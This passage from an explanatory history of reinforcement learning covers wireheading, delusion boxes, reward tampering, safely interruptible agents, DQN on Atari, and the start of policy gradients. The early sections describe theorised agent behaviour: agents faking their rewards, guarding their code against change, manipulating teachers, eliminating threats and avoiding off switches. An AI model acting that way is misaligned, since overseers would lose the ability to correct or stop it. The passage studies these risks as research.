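A short calculation shows when a reinforcement-learning agent would use a delusion box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least P, because the agent receives the full reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it has an expected reward of at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward by ordinary work if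 there were no box. Trying the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If ordinary work earns 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one. If ordinary work earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91 percent.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty because it values a goal half as much for every step of delay. Suppose that faking the right observations takes 3 steps and achieving the goal properly takes 10. Faking is then worth P × 2⁻³ and achieving the goal properly is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent fakes the observations whenever P is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Wireheading can therefore arise without a reward signal, since this agent has only a goal that its designers defined in terms of what it observes.

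The prediction-seeking agent makes fewer mistakes in learning that it has a box than in learning to understand a complicated world. Once it knows about the box, it can feed itself an endless predictable pattern and never be wrong again. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for a box that only returns what the agent programmed it to return, because only observations it could not have predicted rule out possible environments.

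Ring and Orseau presented these points as "statements" with "arguments", and proved them only where they could. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent, for instance, concerns a version that already knows the true environment. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the most suitable design for a general AI, but this is hard to accept as a safety proposal. The agent does what its designers specified, but they specified only that it should learn, so it would have no reason to leave people alone if interfering with them were informative.

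### Agents that can die

The second half of the paper shows why a wireheading agent is not necessarily harmless, even though it could sit with its box and do nothing else. Ring and Orseau moved the agent's program into the world, where other things could read and overwrite it. They also defined a "survival agent", which earns 1 for every step on which its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

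They then considered a simple case in which, if something overwrites the reinforcement-learning agent, a fixed "simpleton" program replaces it and always sets the box to output zero. While the original program runs, the agent can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 on every step. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact. The survival agent is scored the same way, so the two have the same optimal behaviour. The reinforcement-learning agent no longer has an incentive to do its task, but it has a strong incentive to watch for anyone who might change its code. It can still do this while using the box, because it can fake the reward and still receive the rest of its information about the world.

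The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder trade-off because deceiving themselves keeps them from observing the world. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box undisturbed, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

Hutter considered a similar question in 2012. He imagined Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO with AIXI as its brain and a reward that combined the state of its battery and body with marks from a teacher. He asked whether the robot would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its reward system. He answered "Likely no", because it would die and lose its future reward, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. Their mortal agents suggest otherwise, because the risk of death gives an agent a reason to protect itself, and once it is safe it can still take the drug. Hutter also expected the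 robot to manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward. He said people should investigate such questions rigorously before trying the experiment.

### Proposals for a different goal

At the same conference, Daniel Dewey argued that the problem was reinforcement learning itself. His paper *Learning What to Value* (2011) argued that the only goal reinforcement learning can give an agent in the real world is to maximise expected reward, which does not match human goals. Designers can try to arrange for the agent to receive reward only when people get what they want, but a sufficiently capable agent will look for other ways to get reward.

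Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about what it should value. It considers many possible utility functions, each a rule that scores whole histories of actions and observations, and gives each one a probability that changes with the evidence. It then takes the action with the highest expected score, averaged over the possible outcomes and utility functions. A history in which the agent tampered with its own inputs is visibly different from one in which it did not, so the utility functions can score it lower. Dewey's proposal leaves the designer to decide what should count as evidence for one utility function over another, which is the hard part. If the agent could make an easily satisfied utility function more probable by faking evidence, it would again have a reason to tamper with its inputs.

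Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2012 that the agent should build a model of the world from its observations and calculate utility from the state of that model. Suppose its task is to keep a room warm. If the agent maximises the thermometer reading, it can heat the thermometer instead of the room. A model-based utility function depends on the room's temperature in the agent's model, and an accurate model predicts that heating the thermometer will leave the room cold.

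An obvious objection is that the agent's model may be wrong. On his page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replied that an agent with a bad model would have much simpler problems than wireheading. His example was that he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. The reply is fair, but a good model is not enough. Someone, or some procedure, still has to identify which part of the model the agent has built corresponds to the temperature of the room, and this is far harder for human welfare than for temperature. In his book, Hibbard (2014) thanked Orseau and Richard Sutton for corrections and suggestions, so at least one leading figure in mainstream RL had read this work.

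Hutter himself later contributed to the case against unrestricted reward maximisers. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), he, Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi accepted that AIXI would hijack its reward and therefore cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks. Their alternative agent maximises only the reward within the current episode, which it spends in a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent would gain nothing from influencing the outside world. The algorithm is well defined but would take far too much computation to run, and they offered it as a pattern for practical systems.

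### Would a trained agent want reward?

In 2022 Cohen and Hutter, with Michael Osborne, gave a more general version of the wireheading argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagined a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two explanations, that its reward is the number on the display or that it is the number the camera sees. A capable agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that it should control what the camera sees. From then on, it can always use more resources to slightly reduce the chance that someone will take the paper away, which would put it in conflict with people who need those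 resources.

The argument depends on several assumptions, which the three of them listed. Among other things, the agent must form hypotheses at least as well as a person does, plan rationally under uncertainty, and start without a strong bias against the camera explanation. It must also lose little reward by running the experiment with the paper. They considered these assumptions contestable but likely to hold for a sufficiently advanced agent.

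Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the premise in an essay from the same year, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. AIXI chooses actions using a formula that includes reward, whereas policy-gradient training uses reward to make the computations that led to a rewarded action more likely to recur. The trained network need not represent reward as a goal. Turner gives the example of an agent whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the agent puts rubbish in the bin. Training strengthens whatever made the agent notice rubbish and pick it up. The agent might later learn that it could press the button itself, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to press it. A network that has come to pursue tidy rooms might even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting training would change what it pursues.

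The disagreement depends on how a system chooses its actions. The theorists' argument applies directly to a system that forecasts reward and takes the action with the highest forecast, because it can use its model to predict that tampering would increase its reward, even if it has never tampered before. Q-learning also picks actions by their expected reward, but it learns those values only from experience. In the corridor described earlier, an untried action kept its starting value of zero. A Q-learning agent would therefore discover tampering only by accident, through exploration. The high reward would then raise the action's value, and the agent would repeat it. Policy gradients would likewise reinforce tampering if it happened during training.

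Turner's objection is therefore strongest for kinds of tampering that never occurred in training. It gives reason to doubt that every RL agent seeks reward, but it doesn't establish what a trained network does pursue. It also doesn't address the problem of a reward function that rewards the wrong behaviour, since training will strengthen that behaviour whatever the agent represents as its goal.

### Two answers to a questionnaire

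In 2011, people who built learning agents already disagreed widely about the risks of their work. That year a blogger emailed AI researchers a list of questions on the subject. Those who answered included Legg and Michael Littman, then at Rutgers University, who had co-written the 1996 survey of reinforcement learning.

Legg gave a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe happened first. Asked how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of reaching that level, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Littman thought extinction through AI extremely unlikely and expected human stupidity to be the cause if society did collapse.

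Legg and Littman were closer on whether a machine could quickly improve itself to far beyond human level. Legg thought the people who understood the machine were more likely to scale it up than the machine itself was, and that further improvement after that might be very fast or might prove impossible. Littman thought there was essentially no chance of a sudden leap. He thought intelligence comes from trying things in the world and seeing what works, and that even a very clever machine cannot get around this by examining its own code. This view is natural for someone who studies learning by trial and error, but it is also a real objection to the AIXI tradition, which places all the difficulty in the agent's calculations.

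Neither Littman nor Legg had much hope of proving an AI safe in advance. Littman pointed out that people aren't provably friendly either. Legg saw a "chicken and egg issue", because researchers could hardly make something safe before they understood what it was or how it would work. He thought some theoretical questions were already worth studying, but that any abstract analysis would be shaky.

Littman and Legg differed most on public awareness of AI risk. Littman found people oversensitive to it, since even harmless demonstrations prompted questions about killer robots, and he thought they needed a better technical understanding to judge the risks. Legg said awareness was too low, but he feared that once mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

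The last question was what milestone would mean that human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could teach itself many very different games from raw sensory input and apply what it had understood in one game to the next. Two years later, DeepMind showed only the first half of this. Its deep Q-networks learned Atari games from the screen, but each game had its own network, and nothing carried over from one to the next.

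### Safely interruptible agents

By 2016 Orseau had joined DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, and was working on a narrower question with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), they assumed that the reward was correct and asked what an agent would learn from being stopped by a person.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. Half the time it goes out, it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, so it earns nothing. Going out then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The people did not want to change the robot's task, but their interventions changed it anyway. By the same process, an agent could learn to disable its off switch. Newspapers described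 the work as Google's "big red button", although a button is easy to build and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption should override the agent's choice of action without changing its observations or rewards. When an authorised person presses a button, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. The learning algorithm treats those actions as if the agent had chosen them itself. An agent is "safely interruptible" if, despite many interruptions, it learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

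Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Suppose an agent arrives in a state where its best next action is worth 10, and an interruption forces it to take one worth 4. The immediate reward is 0 and the discount is 0.9.

Q-learning's target: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Sarsa's target: 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so the interruption does not affect the update. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, so it learns that this state leads to a poor result. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's targets average 6.3. If the agent could instead take a detour that avoids the button and is worth 7, Sarsa would favour the detour and Q-learning would not. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa can be fixed by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one forced by the interruption.

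The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite Markov decision process and a shrinking learning rate, which the method needs anyway, but it also adds other conditions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent, and rewards must have fixed limits. The agent must also keep exploring despite the interruptions, and its own policy must become less random over time. Since constant interruptions could prevent it from exploring, the agent must ignore some of them at first. The share it obeys can rise towards 100 percent, but only slowly. Under one of the schedules in the paper, with its constant set to 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 percent of button presses after a million steps. That rate may be acceptable for a warehouse robot in the rain, but it is too high for an emergency stop.

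*New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, presented the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of designing agents that do not resist correction. The approach makes an agent indifferent to interruptions, but it gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. If the shortest route to a box ran over the button's cable, nothing in Q-learning would discourage the agent from cutting it. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, such as policy gradients, can easily be made safe. Interruptions announced in advance were another unsolved case, because the agent should prepare for them by finishing or securing its work, without trying to prevent them.

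The paper's largest gap concerns agents that model the interruptions and plan around them. It covers one ideal planner, a relative of AIXI that explores more. That agent can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense, averaged over time, because its model of the environment leaves out the interruptions and so it doesn't plan for them. Orseau and Armstrong gave a small example of an agent that does. The agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0.9 per step, or move between two states and get 1 per step. In one of those states, an interruption can force it to take an action that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions and staying is worth 1.8. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, moving is worth less than 1.75. A policy that is optimal given the interruptions therefore always stays put and never enters the state where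 someone could interrupt it.

A capable agent could reach the same conclusion if it learned from experience that its choices were sometimes overruled. Also in 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied such an agent in the off-switch game, in which the agent can reason about why a person might want to switch it off.

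## Deep Q-networks: learning Atari games from the screen

While theorists were studying agents that nobody could build, a team at Legg's company, DeepMind, built one that learned seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen. The team gave it no rules, no list of objects and no advice on strategy. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described the program and named it the deep Q-network, or DQN. DQN is Watkins's Q-learning with a many-layered neural network in place of the table of values, a combination that theorists had shown could diverge.

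### What had changed by 2013

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. It made far fewer errors than any rival. The network learned its own features from labelled photographs, whereas most earlier vision programs had relied on features that people designed, such as edge detectors. Training took an enormous amount of arithmetic, which Krizhevsky ran on graphics processors. These chips were built to draw video games and can do thousands of simple calculations at once. DeepMind's team reused his code, which accepted only square images, so DQN receives a square section of the Atari screen.

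This success mattered to reinforcement learning because the linear methods the field had turned to in the 1990s also needed people to supply the features. A network that could find its own features might remove that limit.

Researchers had also gained a shared test, the Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling released in 2012. (Veness had earlier led the work on the AIXI approximation.) The environment emulates an Atari 2600 console and gives a learning program the screen image and the score. By 2016 it supported more than 50 games. All use the same interface, so researchers could run one algorithm on many games and compare their scores with other people's. The games' makers had designed them to challenge people, not to suit any learning algorithm.

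Most of DQN's components predated it. In the early 1990s Long-Ji Lin had combined Q-learning with a simple neural network and "experience replay", in which the agent stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly. His agents received a short description of their situation instead of an image. In 2005 Martin Riedmiller published neural fitted Q-learning, which trains a network on all of the agent's stored experience at once. That works for small problems, but each round of training takes more computation as the stored data grows. In 2010 Riedmiller and Sascha Lange applied the method to camera images by first training a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers. The compression network was trained without any information about the task, so it could discard details that mattered for choosing actions. Riedmiller and six coauthors wrote the 2013 paper, in which a single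 network learned both to pick out useful features of the image and to estimate the value of each action.

### From the screen to the joystick

An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours and changes 60 times a second. DQN converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 by 84 pixels and keeps an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It then stacks the last four squares. A single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so it isn't a state in a Markov decision process. Four images in a row show the ball's direction and speed.

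The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, making 15 decisions a second. In Space Invaders, the enemy lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible when the agent saw only every fourth frame, so the team used every third frame for that game. This was the only setting they changed between games.

The stack of images goes into a convolutional network. Its first layer has 16 filters, each with an 8 by 8 grid of weights for each of the four images. A filter slides across the picture four pixels at a time and gives a high output wherever the picture matches its pattern. It uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that has learned to detect a ball can detect it anywhere on the screen. This layer produces 16 maps of 20 by 20 numbers. The next layer applies 32 filters of 4 by 4 weights to those maps, in steps of two, and produces 32 maps of 9 by 9.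 A layer of 256 ordinary units then combines all these numbers.

The last layer has one output for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each output is the network's estimate of Q(s, a) for that action. DQN therefore evaluates all the actions in one pass, whereas some earlier networks took the action as an input and had to run once for each action. With 18 actions, the network has about 680,000 weights, compared with TD-Gammon's 8,000.

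### Learning from stored experience

The weights start at random values, so at first the outputs mean nothing. At every decision, the program goes through the same steps:

1. It takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest output. The value of ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there.
2. It sends the action to the game and receives a reward and the next image.
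3. It stores the old stack of images, the action, the reward and the new stack as one "transition" in a replay memory. The memory holds the most recent million frames and discards the oldest.
4. It draws a "minibatch" of 32 transitions at random from the memory and calculates a target for each one.
5. It adjusts the weights slightly to bring its estimates closer to the targets.

The target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, and the quantity to reduce, called the loss, is the squared error:

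y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ)

L(θ) = average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

θ stands for all of the network's weights, and the average covers the 32 transitions. If the game ended on that step, y is r. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2, the move brings a reward of 1, and the estimate for the best action in the next state is 3. At a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so the error is 1.97. The program calculates how each weight affects the output for "left" and adjusts each weight slightly to raise that output. It treats the target as a fixed number in this calculation, although the target also came from the network.

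The random draw in step 4 deals with two problems. Standard methods for training deep networks assume that the examples are independent, as photographs in a shuffled pile roughly are. The last 32 decisions of an Atari game cover about two seconds, during which the picture hardly changes, so together they contain little more information than one.

The data also shift as the agent learns. Mnih and colleagues gave the example of an agent that rates moving left as best, so nearly all of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen. If an update then makes moving right look better, the experience shifts to the right side. A network that trains only on the latest events can therefore swing between policies, settle on a poor one or diverge.

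With a replay memory, each minibatch mixes transitions from many games and many earlier versions of the policy, so a change in the agent's behaviour alters the mixture only gradually. Replay also lets the agent learn from each transition more than once. Schaul, Quan and colleagues calculated in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) that the later version of DQN used each transition eight times on average, since it drew 32 stored transitions for every four new ones. Its memory of a million transitions held more than 18 hours of play.

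Replay requires off-policy learning, because most of the stored events came from older policies. The team therefore chose Q-learning over Sarsa, but this gave DQN all three ingredients of the "deadly triad", so its learning could in theory diverge. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of the seven games, though they had no proof that it could not happen. The average score was too noisy to show steady progress, because a small change in the weights can send the agent to quite different parts of a game. They instead tracked the network's value estimates for a fixed set of states. The estimates rose smoothly, but researchers at DeepMind later found that they were often too high, which makes the rise weaker evidence of progress.

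### Training on clipped rewards

Scores in the games are on very different scales, and a learning rate that suits small rewards can be far too high for large ones. The team therefore counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training, which let them use one learning rate for all seven games.

Clipping also meant that DQN did not learn to maximise the score. Suppose a player has time to hit either one target worth 100 points or two worth 10 points each. The single target adds 80 more points to the score, but after clipping it earns a reward of 1, while the pair earns 2. An agent that learned perfectly from clipped rewards would pick the pair every time. The team acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance for this reason, and they always reported the real score, which showed the combined effect of clipping and imperfect learning. This is an early case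 in deep RL of designers knowingly training an agent on a reward that differed from the one they cared about, because the substitute was easier to learn from.

### Results on seven games

The table gives average scores from the 2013 paper. Sarsa and Contingency are earlier methods that used a weighted sum of features. The human score is an expert player's median after about two hours of playing each game.

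| Game | Random play | Sarsa | Contingency | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

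DQN beat both earlier methods on every game, although they used images with the background removed and each colour in its own channel. In many Atari games, this preprocessing nearly amounts to labelling the objects. DQN was given grey images and had to learn to pick out the objects itself.

The deep Q-network beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues called its Beam Rider score close to human, but it was only 55% of the expert's (4,092 against 7,456). On Q\*bert and Seaquest, the network scored about a tenth of the expert's total or less. The researchers attributed these weak results to the games' need for long-term strategy.

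The paper claims a record on only six of the seven games because an evolutionary method had scored higher on Space Invaders. Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues had bred a separate network for each game by keeping and varying the ones that scored best. Their best single game of Space Invaders, played with the help of a hand-made object detector, scored 1,720, compared with 1,075 for DQN's best. The evolved networks always played the same way, and some exploited flaws in the games' design to score points. Mnih and colleagues doubted that such strategies would still work under small random changes. DQN's own play included some randomness, since it made one move in twenty at random during testing.

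One figure in the paper shows the network's estimate of the return during Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. The estimate jumps when an enemy appears at the edge of the screen, peaks when the agent's torpedo is about to hit it, and falls back once the enemy is gone. The reward comes only with the hit, so temporal-difference learning had passed the value back to the enemy's first appearance, as it did along the corridor in the first section.

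### The 2015 version

In February 2015 the team, by then part of Google, published a larger version in the journal *Nature*. It had a third convolutional layer and about 1.7 million weights. The team still trained a separate network from scratch for each game, but used the same settings for all 49 games.

The main change to the algorithm was the target network. In the 2013 version, every update changed the same weights that produced the next target, so an estimate that rose could raise its own target. The new version keeps a second copy of the network, with weights θ⁻, and uses only this copy to calculate targets:

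y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The program copies the current weights into θ⁻ every 10,000 steps. Between copies, θ⁻ stays the same, so the network trains on fixed targets, much as it would in supervised learning.

In the two-state example of divergence in the TD-Gammon section, the weight w started at 1 and grew by 8 percent with every update. With a target network, the target stays at 1.8 until the next copy, so w rises to 1.8 and stops. After the next copy, the target becomes 3.24. The weight still grows without limit, but by 80 percent per copy instead of 8 percent per update. A target network therefore slows this kind of feedback and gives other data time to correct it, but it can't guarantee convergence.

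To find out how much each component contributed, the team trained versions of DQN with and without replay and the target network for 10 million frames each. David Silver, one of DQN's developers, gave the best average scores in slides for ICLR (2015), a machine-learning conference:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
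| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without replay or the target network, the deep network scored 3 on Breakout, hardly better than random play. Replay helped more than the target network on four of the five games, while the target network helped slightly more on Seaquest. These results support the view in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that DQN succeeded by combining standard temporal-difference learning with a deep network and adding ways to keep training stable.

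The team described DQN's overall level as comparable to that of a professional games tester. To compare different games, they put every score on a common scale, which Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives as

100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that random play counts as 0 percent and the tester as 100 percent. The results varied enormously. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), an independent re-implementation, lists the original 2015 scores as 401 on Breakout and 5,286 on Seaquest. By the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), that is nearly 1,400 percent of the human level on Breakout and about 12 percent on Seaquest. An average over all the games says little when a few of them have values like the first. The human scores are not very solid either. The expert of 2013 scored 28,010 on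 Seaquest and −3 on Pong, while the more recent reference values are about 42,055 and 14.6.

DQN's best-known discovery came in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. After 600 games of training, the agent had learned to dig a tunnel around one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounced along the top and cleared bricks by itself. Human players also use this strategy, but the agent found it with only the score to guide it. The network's value estimate rose from about 17 to about 21 just before the ball broke through, and passed 23 once it had.

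### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated it

DQN did no better than random play on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores an underground maze of 24 rooms per level. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) describes how the player earns the first reward, a key. The character has to go down two ladders, cross the screen and a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder, without earning any points along the way.

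DQN explores by taking random actions, choosing from 18 every four frames. An artificial example from Schaul and colleagues shows how quickly this becomes impractical as the route to a reward gets longer. In each of n states, one action leads to the next state and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. Random play reaches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 states. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player can recover from some mistakes, but there are more actions and the route is much longer.

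Until the agent reaches the key, every reward in the replay memory is zero, so the targets consist only of the network's own estimates and contain no information about the reward to pass back. Standing still carries no penalty in this game, so the agent does not learn to avoid that either. In Pong or Breakout, by contrast, an idle player soon loses points or the game, and one that moves at random hits the ball often enough to score.

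People do far better on a first attempt because they recognise a ladder and know what it is for. Hosu and Rebedea supplied some of this knowledge indirectly. They saved 100 positions from a person's game and started each training episode from a random one, so that some episodes began close to a reward. The agent then improved substantially on both Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a detective game with similar difficulties. But they also started the test games from the saved positions, so the result shows that DQN could learn once someone had solved the exploration problem for it, not that it could get through the maze from the beginning.

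### Double DQN and prioritised replay

Two improvements followed within the year. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Hado van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and Silver addressed Q-learning's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.5. Q-learning uses the larger estimate in its target, and the error spreads to earlier states.

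Double DQN uses the current network to pick the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. If the two networks made independent errors, the average in this example would be 0, as it should be. Their errors are only partly independent because the target network is an older copy of the current one. Even so, the change reduced the overestimates and improved the scores on several games without requiring an additional network.

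Schaul and colleagues changed which memories the program replays. DQN draws memories with equal probability, including the thousands in which nothing unexpected happened, and discards some without ever using them. Prioritised replay draws a memory more often if the network's last prediction for it was badly wrong. Under one of their settings, a memory with an error ten times as large is drawn about four times as often. Because this distorts the mixture of data, the program makes smaller changes in response to the memories it replays most. The method beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games and raised the median from 48 to 106 percent of the human score. Added to Double DQN, it raised the median over 57 games from 111 to 128 percent and made learning about twice as fast.

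In 2017, *Rainbow* (2017) combined these two methods with four others in a single agent and set a new record on the Atari games.

### Objections to the results

The 2015 agents trained for 50 million decisions per game. At 15 decisions a second, that is about 926 hours, or more than 38 days of continuous play, whereas the human expert in the 2013 comparison had about two hours. The comparison is not entirely fair to the agent, since an adult already knows what balls, walls and ladders are. But the amount of play an agent needs matters a great deal for practical use. An emulator can run much faster than real time, so the 2017 re-implementation needed only about three days per game, and the original code about ten and a half days on the same equipment. A physical robot has to practise in real time, and its mistakes can break things.

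Another objection is that the agents may have learned particular sequences of moves instead of the game. The emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same result. Researchers therefore began each test game with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. A harder test starts the agent from positions that a person reached during play, which prevents it from relying on one memorised path. Schaul and colleagues reported that under this test DQN's median was only 48 percent of the human score, and that it beat the human on just 15 of the 49 games. These positions came from the same games, with the same graphics and rules, so there is little reason to expect that an agent that lost much of its skill there would cope with larger changes. Legg's 2011 milestone would also have required learning to carry over from one game to another, and nothing DQN learned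 did.

Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credited DQN with having "kickstarted the field" of deep RL. They wrote that such methods worked best with a well-defined environment, a clear reward that the agent cannot easily game, and plenty of experience and computing power. Atari games come close to meeting all these conditions, though Whittlestone et al. noted that real tasks rarely do. The games also come with a score, so DQN's developers did not have to write a reward function themselves.

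### Later Atari agents

Exploration remained the hardest part for several years. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human reference level on all 57 games of the standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, attributes its success to a "meta-controller" that adjusts how much the agent explores and how far ahead it looks. The agent has to do more of both in a maze with few rewards than in Pong.

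Researchers then worked on learning from less play. A common test, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, which is just under two hours of play and close to what the human expert had in 2013. Other experiments allow more play than this but less than the earlier work did. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on the same 26 games for 1.25 million decisions each, or about 23 hours. Its agents, a later type, predict the probabilities of different returns instead of a single average. They still have the convolutional layers of the 2015 network, a replay memory of a million transitions, minibatches of 32 and a target network that changes every 10,000 decisions.

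Researchers also still use the difficult games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tested agents on ten games from a set chosen for its difficulty. An "option" is a course of action that lasts for many steps, such as climbing a ladder. An agent that explores by trying whole options needs to make far fewer correct choices in a row than one that picks every joystick movement separately. The agents in the main experiments trained for 200 million frames per game, the same amount of play as DQN had in 2015.

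In the newest comparison, *AtariBench* (2026) tested several general-purpose models that can interpret images and text, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 Atari games. It compared them with RL agents on the 16 games for which trained agents were publicly available, and the RL agents came first on 14. Each RL agent had trained only on the game it played, so the result is better evidence of the value of long practice on a single task than of which kind of system would learn an unfamiliar game sooner.

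## Policy gradients: from simulated walking to Go and language models

DQN scores each of at most 18 joystick moves and picks the one with the highest score. A robot's possible actions can't be listed this way, because each joint can apply any force within a range. Finding the maximum in Q-learning's formula would therefore require a hard search at every step. Policy gradient methods avoid that search because their network outputs the policy directly, either as a probability for each action or as the average and spread of the force to apply. Training then makes the actions that led to a high return more likely.

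### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule and named it REINFORCE. In the simplest case, the agent takes one action a and receives a reward r(a). If θ stands for the policy's weights, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a; θ) r(a)

and its slope is

∂J/∂θ = Σₐ r(a) ∂π(a; θ)/∂θ

This sum includes the rewards of actions the agent has not tried, so the agent can't calculate it. The solution is to use the slope of a logarithm. Since ∂ log π/∂θ equals (∂π/∂θ)/π, one can replace ∂π/∂θ with π × ∂ log π/∂θ:

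∂J/∂θ = Σₐ π(a; θ) [ r(a) ∂ log π(a; θ)/∂θ ]

Each bracket now carries the probability that the agent takes that action, so the whole sum is the average of the bracket over the agent's own behaviour. A single trial gives an estimate that is correct on average, which leads to the update

change in θ = α r ∂ log π(a; θ)/∂θ

Suppose a policy has a score for each of two actions and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^score. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, and the step size α is 0.2. The slope of log π is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the chosen action's score and −0.5 for the other's. The scores therefore move to 0.1 and −0.1, and the probability of the first action rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55.

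The rule extends to whole episodes. An episode's probability is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they contribute nothing to the slope. This leaves the final reward multiplied by the sum of ∂ log π over every action in the episode. The agent needs no model of the environment, but every action gets the same credit, so winning a game also makes the agent's blunders in that game more likely.

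### Baselines and critics

In the example above, the chosen action became more likely simply because its reward was positive. Suppose instead that the first action earns 10 and the second 11. If the agent tries the first action, that action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88, although it is the worse of the two. Williams's general rule therefore subtracts a baseline b, such as the average reward so far, from the reward. The table gives the change in the first action's score.

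| Action taken | Reward | Change with no baseline | Change with a baseline of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
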